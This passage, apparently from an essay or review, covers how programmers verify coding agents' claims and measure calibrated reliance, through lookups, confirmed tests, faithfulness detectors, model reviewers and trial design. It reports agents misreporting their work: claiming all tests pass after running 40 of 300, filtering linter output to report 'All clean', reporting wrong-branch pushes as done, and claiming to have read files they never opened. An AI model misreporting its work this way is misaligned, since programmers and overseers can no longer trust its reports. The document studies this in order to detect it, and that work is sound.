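A cue also has to show the programmer what to do. Even with the likely edits marked, one participant couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted part, add to it or rewrite the line. People in this experiment found a list of alternative tokens of little use because typing a missing colon was faster. HiLDe's users did value alternatives, probably because choosing between ways of storing a password requires knowledge many of them lacked. For an agent's report, the most useful action is usually to run or look something up, and a cue that shows the result is even better.

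The hardest failure to prevent through design is that people assume unmarked code is correct and complete, as some participants in this experiment did. HiLDe led people to safer ways of checking a file's location, but nobody using it closed a loophole involving links between files. The one participant who closed it had used the ordinary tool and consulted outside documentation.

One task in the highlighting experiment shows how this can happen. The completion added an unwanted zero to every result, and the likely-edit version highlighted only that zero. Deleting it made all the tests pass but left one special case wrong. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the faulty version, compared with three of ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted and two of eleven who saw no highlights. The highlight didn't clearly make the mistake more common, but the people who made it after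 seeing the highlight submitted their code after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other groups. The groups are too small for this to prove much, but it is what one would expect if people stopped looking for errors once they had dealt with the highlight.

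## Signals that check the claim

A verification signal shows the programmer the result of checking a claim against something outside the model's output, such as a package registry, a running program or the project's history. Highlights and hedges, by contrast, leave her with a suspicion that she still has to investigate. An editor can look up a package name as soon as an assistant writes it, but nobody can confirm that a fix works for customers until they have it. Earlier checks reduce the amount of work she builds on a false claim.

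The table below gives the earliest signal that can expose each kind of false claim, and what could still be wrong after that check passes.

| The claim | Earliest signal that can expose it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This package exists | Registry lookup, as the name appears | An attacker may own the name |
| This function or option exists | Lookup in the installed library, as the name appears | It may do something other than its name suggests |
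| These values fit together | Type check, moments after the edit | The value may have the right type and be wrong |
| This code computes the right result | Live display of values on an example | Other inputs may fail |
| This code does what you asked | A test the programmer has confirmed | The test may leave something out |
| The check passed | The command rerun outside the agent | The check may not cover the claim |
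| I changed these seven places | A report linked to the changes | The changes may not work |
| The fix is in this pull request, or live | The version found at the destination | The fix may be faulty |
| The task is complete | A test of the final effect | Conditions nobody tried may fail |
| This caused the fault | A rerun with only the suspected cause changed | There may be a second cause |

### Lookup and type checks

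Looking up a name works as a check even when the model sounds very confident. An editor that has indexed the installed payments library can underline the invented function `cancel_charge` at once, without any action from the programmer, because the library contains no such function.

The lookup has to check the version of the library that the project uses, since a function in version 3 may be missing from version 2. Searching a registry for the name in the code can wrongly flag a real package, such as PyYAML, which is imported as `yaml`. The search will also accept an invented name if an attacker has registered it. A tool could reduce that danger by also showing the package's age, since a name registered last week deserves a closer look.

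A type checker goes one step further. It compares the kinds of values that pieces of code exchange, without running the program, so it can catch code that passes a customer's name where a function expects a number. It would not have helped the web shop, because the second charge for an order has the same type as the first. Somebody has to run the code to find that kind of mistake.

### Watching the values

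In live programming, the editor reruns the program after every edit and displays each variable's value next to the line that sets it. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested whether this helps people judge an assistant's suggestions. Fifteen of the 17 participants were students. Eight participants saw live values, and the other nine had to press a Run button and read the output.

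Each participant got two tasks, with five prepared suggestions and ten minutes for each. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string of DNA, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five suggestions did this correctly. The other task was to compute statistics from a table of dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

All six failed attempts to judge the suggestions were by people without live values. Three people submitted a DNA solution that ignored the rule about ties. In the other three, the participant ran out of time before working out which suggestions for the dog task were right. The researchers count these three as under-reliance, although running out of time is different from rejecting correct code. The difference between the groups was not significant on either task (p = 0.206), and one person accounted for two of the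 six failures.

The recordings suggest why live values might help. The DNA suggestions produced a plausible-looking answer, and the tie was visible only in the intermediate values. Five of the eight people with live values noticed there that several pairs had the same count. Only one person in the other group found the problem by looking at intermediate values. One person who missed it had chosen a suggestion partly because of its opening comment, which falsely described the code as breaking ties alphabetically.

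Live values also reduced reported workload, but only in the dog task. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because the assistant ran on an OpenAI model from 2022. Live display needs a complete program and a small example to run it on, so it suits a single function far better than an agent's changes to a dozen files.

### Tests the programmer confirms

When a programmer approves a test, she decides what the code should do before she judges any of it. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built this step into a tool called TiCoder. TiCoder shows the user a one-line, model-written test, and the user says whether it should pass. The tool then runs every candidate program against the test and discards those that conflict with the user's answer.

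In one experiment, 15 programmers from industry and universities did three small tasks, each with a different version of an AI assistant. Each task had five candidate programs. One was correct, and four had bugs that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had to say whether any of the programs was correct and, if so, which one.

| Average result | No tests | Confirm or reject a test | Supply the expected result |
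|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Seconds per task | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Confirming tests significantly improved people's judgments (p = 0.001), while supplying the result did not. Both versions reduced workload, and the differences in time could be due to chance. Part of the improvement came from removing wrong programs, which left people three or four candidates to choose from instead of five. The researchers had also picked tests that were sure to eliminate at least one candidate, which an ordinary tool can't guarantee.

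People who confirm tests also make mistakes. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer agreed with it. When TiCoder asked participants to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a 3 if the assistant had proposed it, and TiCoder would then have discarded the correct program. In a larger simulation, confirming tests raised the accuracy of generated code by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the answers came from a reference solution and were always correct.

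*Aporia*, a newer tool, applies a similar idea to coding agents. It asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, keeps the answers in a list, and turns each one into a set of tests for the agent's code. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers added features to a website for conference papers, once with Aporia and once with Claude Code, both using the same model. Afterwards, the participants described from memory the rules they had implemented, such as who could see which parts of a paper, and the researchers checked these descriptions against the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the described rules contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing" when any user could open the PDF.

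The tests probably contributed little. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests that either assistant wrote. Participants rated Aporia's tests 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness and its list of decisions 4.4. TiCoder's users had to answer a question about a single line, whereas Aporia's users could ignore whole suites of tests, and mostly did. Five participants used the tests to decide what to try by hand, but few read them closely enough to confirm anything.

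An agent can write the same mistake into both the code and its test. Suppose a web shop's agent decides that customers pay twice because the "Pay" button stays clickable. It disables the button after the first click and adds a test that the button goes grey. The test passes, but a customer whose browser sends the request twice still pays twice. Rerunning the test, even on another machine, would not expose the problem. A useful test needs an expected result that doesn't depend on the agent's diagnosis. Here it can come from the programmer, who knows that two requests for one order should produce one charge. She should also run the test on the old code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.

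Even tests that the agent had no part in writing can miss a lot. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents, uses tests that people have screened for fairness. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 18.6% of 14,446 changes that had passed these tests failed versions that other researchers had strengthened. Some of those failures are probably unfair, since a stricter test can require things that nobody asked for.

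### Running the checks outside the agent

When an agent writes "All tests pass", the obvious check is to run the tests separately. Many teams already have a server that does this for every change and displays the result, so the agent can't misreport it. The agent may still have edited the tests, but the server should make that obvious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example of how far an agent's view of its work can be from an outside check. In 1,750 runs with four models, one model submitted work every time, but the outside check counted only 44% of its tasks as solved.

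Agents also often stop without checking their last edit. *Soei* (2026) examined 893 episodes from everyday use in which an agent changed code, and its classifier labeled 27.4% as ending with no check after the final edit. The researchers audited 30 of these labels and found 22 correct, which would lower the figure to about 20%, before adding any cases the classifier missed. Among 322 to-do items that agents marked as completed after an edit, nearly 60% had no check between the edit and the mark.

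The interface can easily record whether any command has run since the last edit, and it could display that next to the word "completed" without calling a model. If no command has run, the claim is unchecked, though it may well be true. In the web shop, a line reading "40 of 300 tests run" would have immediately contradicted the agent's report.

Some experienced developers already compensate for this by testing code more systematically when they use agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports this behaviour in five of the developers observed. It would be a mistake to demand such testing for everything. A screenshot is enough to check a new button colour, for example, and *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that making tests the default creates work that many requests don't justify.

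### The push that went to the wrong place

Yang and colleagues reconstruct a case in which rerunning the tests would not have helped, because the agent's mistake was to push (upload) its work to the wrong repository. A contributor had opened a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the project, and the changes conflicted with the main code. The user asked the agent to resolve the conflicts. It merged the two versions, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, then pushed the result and reported "Done".

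A pull request follows one branch, a named line of work, in one copy of the project. This one followed a branch in the contributor's fork, but the agent had created a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. After another failed attempt, the agent found the fork, pushed the merged version there, and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to that version and could be merged.

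The false claim was about the code's delivery, so no number of passing tests could have exposed it. Every saved version of a project has its own identifier, and the agent or the interface could have caught the error in seconds by comparing the identifier of the merged version with the one at the head of the pull request.

Yang and colleagues conclude from cases like this that evidence supports a claim only if it matches the claim's object, conditions and state. State usually means the version of the code that the evidence is about. In the pull-request case, the object was wrong because the push had gone to another branch. The object was also wrong when a user wanted an error message to appear on a card. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page and reported that the card would show the message.

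In a database task, the tests ran under the wrong conditions. An agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered tables all got the same indexes, which speed up searches. It announced "All tasks complete" after two tests of the indexes passed, but for tables that already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before adding the indexes. In another case, the version was wrong. An agent said that a fix was "already on that PR", although the team had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed.

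The web shop's evidence falls short under this rule because none of the 40 tests tried a payment, even though they ran on the right program and, presumably, the right version. Jarmak would also tie a test result to the checker's version and the environment where the test ran. A pass on the agent's machine, with a stand-in for the payment service, doesn't show that the test would pass in the live shop.

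### Reports that carry their evidence

An agent's report could make these mismatches easier to see. Yang and colleagues propose that whenever an agent claims success, it should identify the version, the conditions of the check and the supporting record, and say what remains unchecked. The web shop's report might then have read, "Changed the payment form. Ran 40 of 300 tests on this version, and all 40 passed. None covers payments, and I have not tried a double-click." If each statement linked to the log or the changed lines, the programmer could check the report about as fast as she could read it.

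The link should lead to the original record, because an agent can distort evidence before reporting it. One agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The researchers think that showing the remaining line beside the claim would have revealed the gap. That seems optimistic, since anyone who doesn't know the tool would take "No fixes applied" to mean that it found no problems. Showing the full output would have been safer.

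A programmer who checks only whether a response's verdict is correct can miss other problems in the response. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a study in which all 122 labels that the models delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and another 11 went beyond the scope the models had permission for.

Another approach is to show the programmer where in the project the agent has been working. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that draws a project as a map of its functions and marks the parts an agent has just changed. Eight developers used the map and eight had only a chat window. Both groups finished all three tasks and scored about the same on the main measure of how well they understood the project, but those with the map trusted the agent less. Since everyone succeeded, the study can't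 show whether this lower trust better matched the agent's reliability. Developers used conventional tools to verify the work. A second model draws the map and writes its labels, so the map also contains claims that may need checking.

### A detector for unfaithful reports

Few programmers will open every log, but a program could do some of that reading for them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each with the session record, and return a verdict with the relevant excerpts. The comparison follows the researchers' own categories of unfaithful claims. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

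They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 randomly sampled reports that they had already labelled by hand.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims it wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |

In one report, an agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the difference and the plain prompt did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

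The precision of 90.93% depends on how common unfaithful claims are. About 20% of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If an agent makes them less often, a larger share of the claims the detector flags will be false alarms. The following table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to 1,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are false | Right alarms | False alarms | Missed | Chance that an alarm is right |
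|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174 | 18 | 26 | 91% |
| 5% | 43 | 21 | 7 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 22 | 1 | 28% |

When the false-claim rate is 1%, more than two thirds of the alarms are false. The plain prompt does worse, with about 13% of its alarms correct. These figures assume that the detector performs equally well at every false-claim rate, which may be optimistic because an agent that seldom makes false claims might make subtler ones.

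An alarm that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. In the earlier example, if missing a false claim would waste 15 minutes, a three-minute check was worthwhile when the claim had more than a 25% chance of being false. When 1% of claims are false, an alarm raises the chance that a claim is false to 28%, just over that threshold. Getting no alarm is also informative. When 20% of claims are false, about 3% of unflagged claims are false. That is below the 6.25% threshold for a miss that wastes an hour, so the programmer could reasonably accept those claims without checking them.

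Real programmers might not behave this way. After several false alarms in a row, many would probably start to ignore the detector. Yang and colleagues did not test whether FaithDetector affects developers' decisions. They also wrote both the labels and the detector's instructions, so the two may share some errors. The detector can check a claim only against what the session recorded.

### A second model as reviewer

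A second model can also review the code itself before anyone merges it. Shen, Zhang and Wang tested how well this works on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 were right according to stronger tests and the researchers' own corrections. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort. They could read the project and run their own tests, but could not see the official solution.

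| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Right changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong changes. If one change in six is wrong, 83% of changes are right without a reviewer, and 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort are right. That is a real gain for about 12 cents a review, but a programmer who treated approval as proof that a change is right would be relying on it too much.

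The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may check something the original request didn't require, so accepting some of them could have been correct. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose tool puts every change through this kind of review, so their unflattering result is a little more believable.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. If two reviewers each miss 45% of wrong changes, about 20% will get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 45% will when they have exactly the same blind spots. In that case, the second approval gives reassurance without catching any more errors. Shen and colleagues did not test whether a model is more lenient towards code from its own family. Shared blind spots are still a concern, because different models invent many of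 the same package names, and three models that agreed on whether a task would succeed were usually wrong.

Remembering the official fix may also keep a model reviewer from noticing errors. Opus had evidently seen many of the official Django fixes in training, and a model used to label the reviews flagged those in which this memory seemed decisive. In those reviews, Opus accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in the others. Harder changes might explain the gap, but a reviewer could easily be judging the fix it remembers instead of the one it was given.

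When a reviewing model only approves the code, the programmer has just another model's judgment. If the reviewer produces something anyone can run, such as an input on which the new code fails, she can check the problem herself. She then doesn't need to know how reliable the reviewer is or whether it misses the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

### Trusting the green tick

All of these signals can appear as the same small green mark, and people may read more into it than the underlying check supports. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a defect in the other two. The instructions warned that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

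Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants didn't rely on the tick alone but also did something else, such as reading the code, running an example or asking the agent to check its work. In 23 cases, these extra checks were generic. In one task, for instance, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal that, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

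Every group saw a tick, so the experiment can't show how many defects people would have caught without one. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant admitted to making less effort because nothing was at stake. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and, after learning how their work had turned out, 51% in the last three.

A failed check seemed to make people more careful too, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people got the second sequence, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

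The researchers suggest that interfaces could show what a passing check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested. In the web shop, the interface would show "40 of 300 tests passed, payments not tested" instead of a tick. The programmer would then have known to test double-clicking the payment button before she merged.

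## How to test whether reliance is calibrated

A team could test whether a line such as "40 of 300 tests passed, payments not tested" helps its programmers decide which of an agent's claims to believe. It could show the line to only some of the programmers, make sure some of the claims are false, and record which claims each group accepts.

### Two error rates

The four outcomes of accepting or rejecting a claim give two error rates:

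over-reliance rate = false claims accepted ÷ all false claims

under-reliance rate = true claims rejected ÷ all true claims

A team needs to measure both how often people accept faulty AI output and how often they doubt sound output, because the group that does worst on one measure can do better on the other. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged AI-written drafts, some of which contained errors. Some people also received prompts meant to make them think harder. People without prompts doubted sound drafts most often, while those with "what if" prompts accepted faulty drafts most often.

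The team also has to decide in advance what counts as acceptance. A programmer accepts a claim if she merges a change because of it or builds further work on it. She rejects it if she corrects it, redoes the work or tells the agent it is wrong. Checking a true claim before merging still counts as accepting it, so the team should record checks and the time they take separately.

### Discrimination and suspicion

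Anyone can eliminate over-reliance by rejecting every claim. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures separately how well people distinguish false claims from true ones and how readily they reject claims in general. It assumes that every claim raises some doubt, that false claims raise more on average, and that people reject a claim when their doubt exceeds a cut-off. In the standard version, doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for true and false claims.

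Let *H* be the share of false claims that people reject (1 minus the over-reliance rate) and *F* the share of true claims they reject (the under-reliance rate). Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, *d′*, is zero when people reject true and false claims equally often, and it grows as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion, *c*, is positive when people are reluctant to reject claims and negative when they reject them readily.

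Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this method to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted their first judgment, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of only about 0.43. None of the tasks involved programming. Berger and colleagues count accepting good advice as the "hit", which leaves *d′* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so comparing criteria across papers requires checking the convention.

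### A worked trial

In this invented trial, each group makes 200 decisions, on 160 true claims and 40 false ones.

| | No signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 150 of 160 | 120 of 160 |
| False claims accepted | 24 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | 6.25% | 25% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.89 | 0 |
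| Correct decisions | 166 | 150 |

Without the signal, *H* is 0.40 and *F* is 0.0625, so *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.53), or 1.28. With the signal, *H* is 0.75 and *F* is 0.25, so *d′* is 0.67 − (−0.67), or 1.35 when calculated from unrounded values.

The signal reduced over-reliance mostly by making people more suspicious. A team that looked only at over-reliance would miss this and overestimate the signal's benefit. If people had simply become stricter, with *d′* still at 1.28, cutting over-reliance to 25% would have led them to reject about 44 true claims. With the signal, they rejected 40, so better discrimination prevented about four of these rejections.

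Even that small gain could be due to chance. The difference in *d′* has a standard error of about 0.35, so the results are compatible with a change anywhere from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 0.75. The shift in the criterion is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about five times its standard error. The team would need about four times as many claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 0.5 in *d′*.

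Some measures would hide the problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) divides the acceptance rate for good advice by the acceptance rate for bad advice. In the worked trial, this ratio rises from 1.56 to 3.0, which looks like a large improvement, although *d′* has hardly changed. The ratio can rise just because people accept less advice of both kinds.

Bo and colleagues also report the two underlying rates, which makes their results easier to interpret. They gave 400 people hard logic questions and pictures of jars of beans to count, with advice from GPT-4o. Highlighting uncertain words helped people ignore bad advice on the logic questions, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Only a standing reminder to verify the answer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions, where people followed more of the good advice and less of the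 bad. This suggests they got better at telling good advice from bad.

Individual scores need a small correction, because a programmer who catches all four false claims she sees has an *H* of 1, which makes *z* infinite. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend adding 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total. Her *H* then becomes 4.5 ÷ 5, or 0.9. The same correction applies to *F*.

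### When more suspicion is worth it

Making people more suspicious can still be useful if false claims are expensive. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best cut-off. In a simplified form that counts only the costs of errors, it is

β = (true claims ÷ false claims) × (cost of rejecting a true claim ÷ cost of accepting a false one)

A programmer should reject a claim when false claims are at least β times as likely as true ones to raise that level of doubt. The best criterion is then ln(β)/*d′*.

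Suppose rejecting a true claim wastes 10 minutes and accepting a false one wastes 60. Then β is 4 × 10/60, or 0.67, and the best criterion without the signal is −0.32. The group without the signal had a criterion of 0.89, which was far too lenient. Its errors wasted 1,540 minutes, compared with 1,000 for the group with the signal. If accepting a false claim wastes only 15 minutes, the best criterion without the signal is 0.77, so that group was about right, and the signal increased the time wasted from 460 minutes to 550.

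A general warning might make people stricter just as well as the signal does, and cost less to build. The trial should therefore include a third group that sees a warning such as "Agents' reports are sometimes wrong". If the signal works no better than this warning, it probably isn't helping people identify which claims to doubt.

### Time to detection

Catching a false claim before merging is much better than catching it the next morning, so the team should record when each false claim appears and when the programmer first rejects it. The team should measure repair time separately.

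The average time to catch a false claim can be misleading. Suppose people without the signal catch 16 of the 40 false claims after an average of 4 minutes. With the signal, they catch the same 16 after an average of 3 minutes, and 14 harder ones after an average of 12. The average rises from 4 minutes to 7.2, even though people catch the first 16 sooner and would have missed the other 14 without the signal. A better measure is the share of all false claims that people have caught by certain points, such as after five minutes, before merging and before release.

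Speed shouldn't count as success by itself because, as Peh and colleagues point out, someone who passes on an AI's output unread is always the fastest.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Companies can easily collect acceptance rates because their tools already log them. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), one sign of excessive reliance is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. In the worked trial, the group without the signal accepted 87% of claims when 80% were true, so this test would correctly detect excessive reliance. The group with the signal accepted 65% and would pass, although it still accepted a quarter of the false claims.

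Two groups can also accept an AI's suggestions at similar rates but differ in how much they over-rely on it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with one of two chatbots, one much more likely to agree with them than the other. Both groups relied on their chatbot about equally often, but significantly more of the reliance on the agreeable chatbot was over-reliance.

Programmers can accept more claims even if they judge them no differently. Suppose 95% of a new model's claims are correct, up from 80%, and programmers keep the same error rates as the group without the signal. They would accept 92% of claims instead of 87%. A manager who saw only the log couldn't tell whether programmers had become less careful or the model had improved.

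### What surveys miss

Asking programmers how much they trust a tool is even easier. The programming forum Stack Overflow runs the best-known survey of this kind. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that over 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. These were the answers people could choose in 2026:

| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
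|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines all four answers that begin "I trust it". In the 2025 survey, people were asked how far they trusted the accuracy of AI output, and Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) counts those who "highly or somewhat" trusted it. A programmer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could honestly say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output, and Stack Overflow would count her as trusting. If we count only the two answers that mention "many tasks", trust in 2026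 is 23%, which would look like a fall. We therefore can't tell from these two surveys whether trust rose or fell.

The earlier figure is also uncertain. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust in 2025 at 29%, not 31%, down from 40%. The 2025 survey also added a neutral answer option, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), which may explain some of that fall. But distrust rose from 31% to 46% at the same time, which a neutral option can't easily explain. Favourable views of AI tools rose only from about 60% to 62% between 2025 and 2026, which makes a near-tripling of trust hard to believe.

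The respondents are also not a random sample of programmers. Stack Overflow recruited for the 2025 survey mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users were more likely to take part (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*).

Better wording would fix only part of the problem. "When I can easily verify the output" is a sensible policy, but the answer doesn't show whether the 48.0% who chose it verify anything, or whether their checks would expose a false claim. The web shop's programmer could have chosen it sincerely and still merged the payments fix, mistaking "All tests pass" for verification.

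Surveys can still track attitudes if the wording stays the same. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a research programme on software delivery, asks how much people trusted the quality of AI-generated code in the last three months, from "not at all" to "a great deal". A team could ask this before and after its trial and compare each person's answers with the AI suggestions they accepted.

### Planting realistic false claims

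To calculate either error rate, the team has to know which claims are true. A live agent would add false claims of its own, so it is safer to replay recorded sessions whose claims people have already checked, and alter some of those claims. Peh and colleagues use a program to insert errors after the model has replied. When they earlier instructed the model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why.

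*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) contains good examples to base such claims on. In one case, Claude Fable 5 said it had read all of about 100 configuration files. The log showed that it never opened 22 of them, including the one where the researchers had planted a fault. This claim suits a test because it is plausible, the log can disprove it, and anyone who believes it may miss the fault. If the team invents a similar claim, the log must contain evidence against it, because otherwise even a careful participant can't catch it.

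Some true claims should sound surprising. Otherwise, people could score well by rejecting anything odd, and the trial would reward general suspicion.

The share of false claims in the test should be close to what programmers meet at work. The worked trial uses 20%, about the share Yang and colleagues found when they labelled individual claims in agents' reports. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate, at least 9.6%, among checkable claims in the reasoning of four open models. This is only a rough guide to what agents tell users, because the figure covers the models' reasoning, not their reports to users. The rate varied by subject, from 5.5% for claims about what the task required to 14.7% for claims that a particular fix would work.

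Bo and colleagues made about half of their advice wrong, which yields plenty of data on both kinds of error. But people who notice that half of an agent's claims are false should become more suspicious, so their criterion for accepting a claim won't carry over to a workplace where 5% are false. A 5% rate is more realistic, but the team would need 800 claims to get 40 false ones. A rate of 10% to 20% false claims is a reasonable compromise, provided the team doesn't assume that people would be equally suspicious at other rates.

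Bo and colleagues also had people answer each question before seeing the advice. This step suits tests of programmers who ask for a second opinion, but a trial of coding agents should usually leave it out, because people who delegate work seldom have their own answer first.

### A human partner who makes the same errors

To find out whether people treat an AI's errors differently from a colleague's, the team needs a human-partner condition with the same code, claims, errors and delays, where only the description of the partner differs. Singh and colleagues did this for a single snippet of code, but this comparison has to cover a series of reports, including some that turn out to be false.

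A human colleague can't behave identically with every participant, so the test needs a scripted partner. Peh and colleagues describe how PISA, the international school tests, replaced human partners with scripted computer agents in 2015 for this reason. In a pilot study, students' problem-solving scores didn't differ significantly between human and computer partners, but their collaboration scores were higher with computers.

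A script removes much of what makes a colleague different from an AI, such as shared history and the ability to answer an unexpected question. The trial would therefore measure the effect of believing a human made the claim, which is narrower than the effect of working with one. If the colleague is fictional, the team also has to tell participants so afterwards.

Half of the participants in each condition should see the signal. The team can then check whether the signal helps people tell correct claims from false ones with both partners, or only makes them more suspicious of the AI.

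### Before and after the first error

Participants should do enough work before the first revealed error for researchers to see how they normally behave. Researchers should then make sure every participant learns that a particular claim was false, for example by having the program fail in front of them after the AI says it has been fixed. If only some participants noticed the error, researchers couldn't separate its effects from differences in how carefully people check.

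People get faster and more tired during a trial, so comparing their behavior before and after an error isn't enough. Researchers could randomly choose when each person's first revealed error occurs, then compare people who have just seen one with people at the same stage who haven't. For each kind of claim, they should separately measure how often people accept false claims and how often they reject true ones. If an agent misreports its tests, people may be sensible to reject more of its test reports, but if they also start rejecting its true statements about syntax, their distrust has spread too far.

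Measuring how trust recovers takes far longer than the few minutes of Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. A team might run six sessions over three weeks and reveal the error in the third. Afterwards, some groups should see only accurate reports, and others a partner that keeps making false claims. If reliance is calibrated, trust should return in the first groups and stay low in the others. If it returns equally in both, people may just be forgetting the error.

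The team should assign each programmer to one condition and account for the similarity between decisions by the same person. Suppose ten programmers each judge 20 claims, and a tenth of the variation in their decisions comes from differences between people. Their 200 decisions then contain about as much information as 69 independent ones (200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1)). Adding programmers therefore helps more than giving each one more claims.

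A company can run smaller versions of this test on its own staff. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes such exercises and suggests they could test for under-reliance as well as over-reliance. The planted claims should concern a copy of the system, so that missing one can't affect customers.

Some people will stop using the assistant before the last session. Those who lost the most trust are the most likely to quit, so leaving them out would make recovery look better than it was. The team should report how many people quit in each condition and, if those people agree, keep recording how long the same tasks take them without the assistant.
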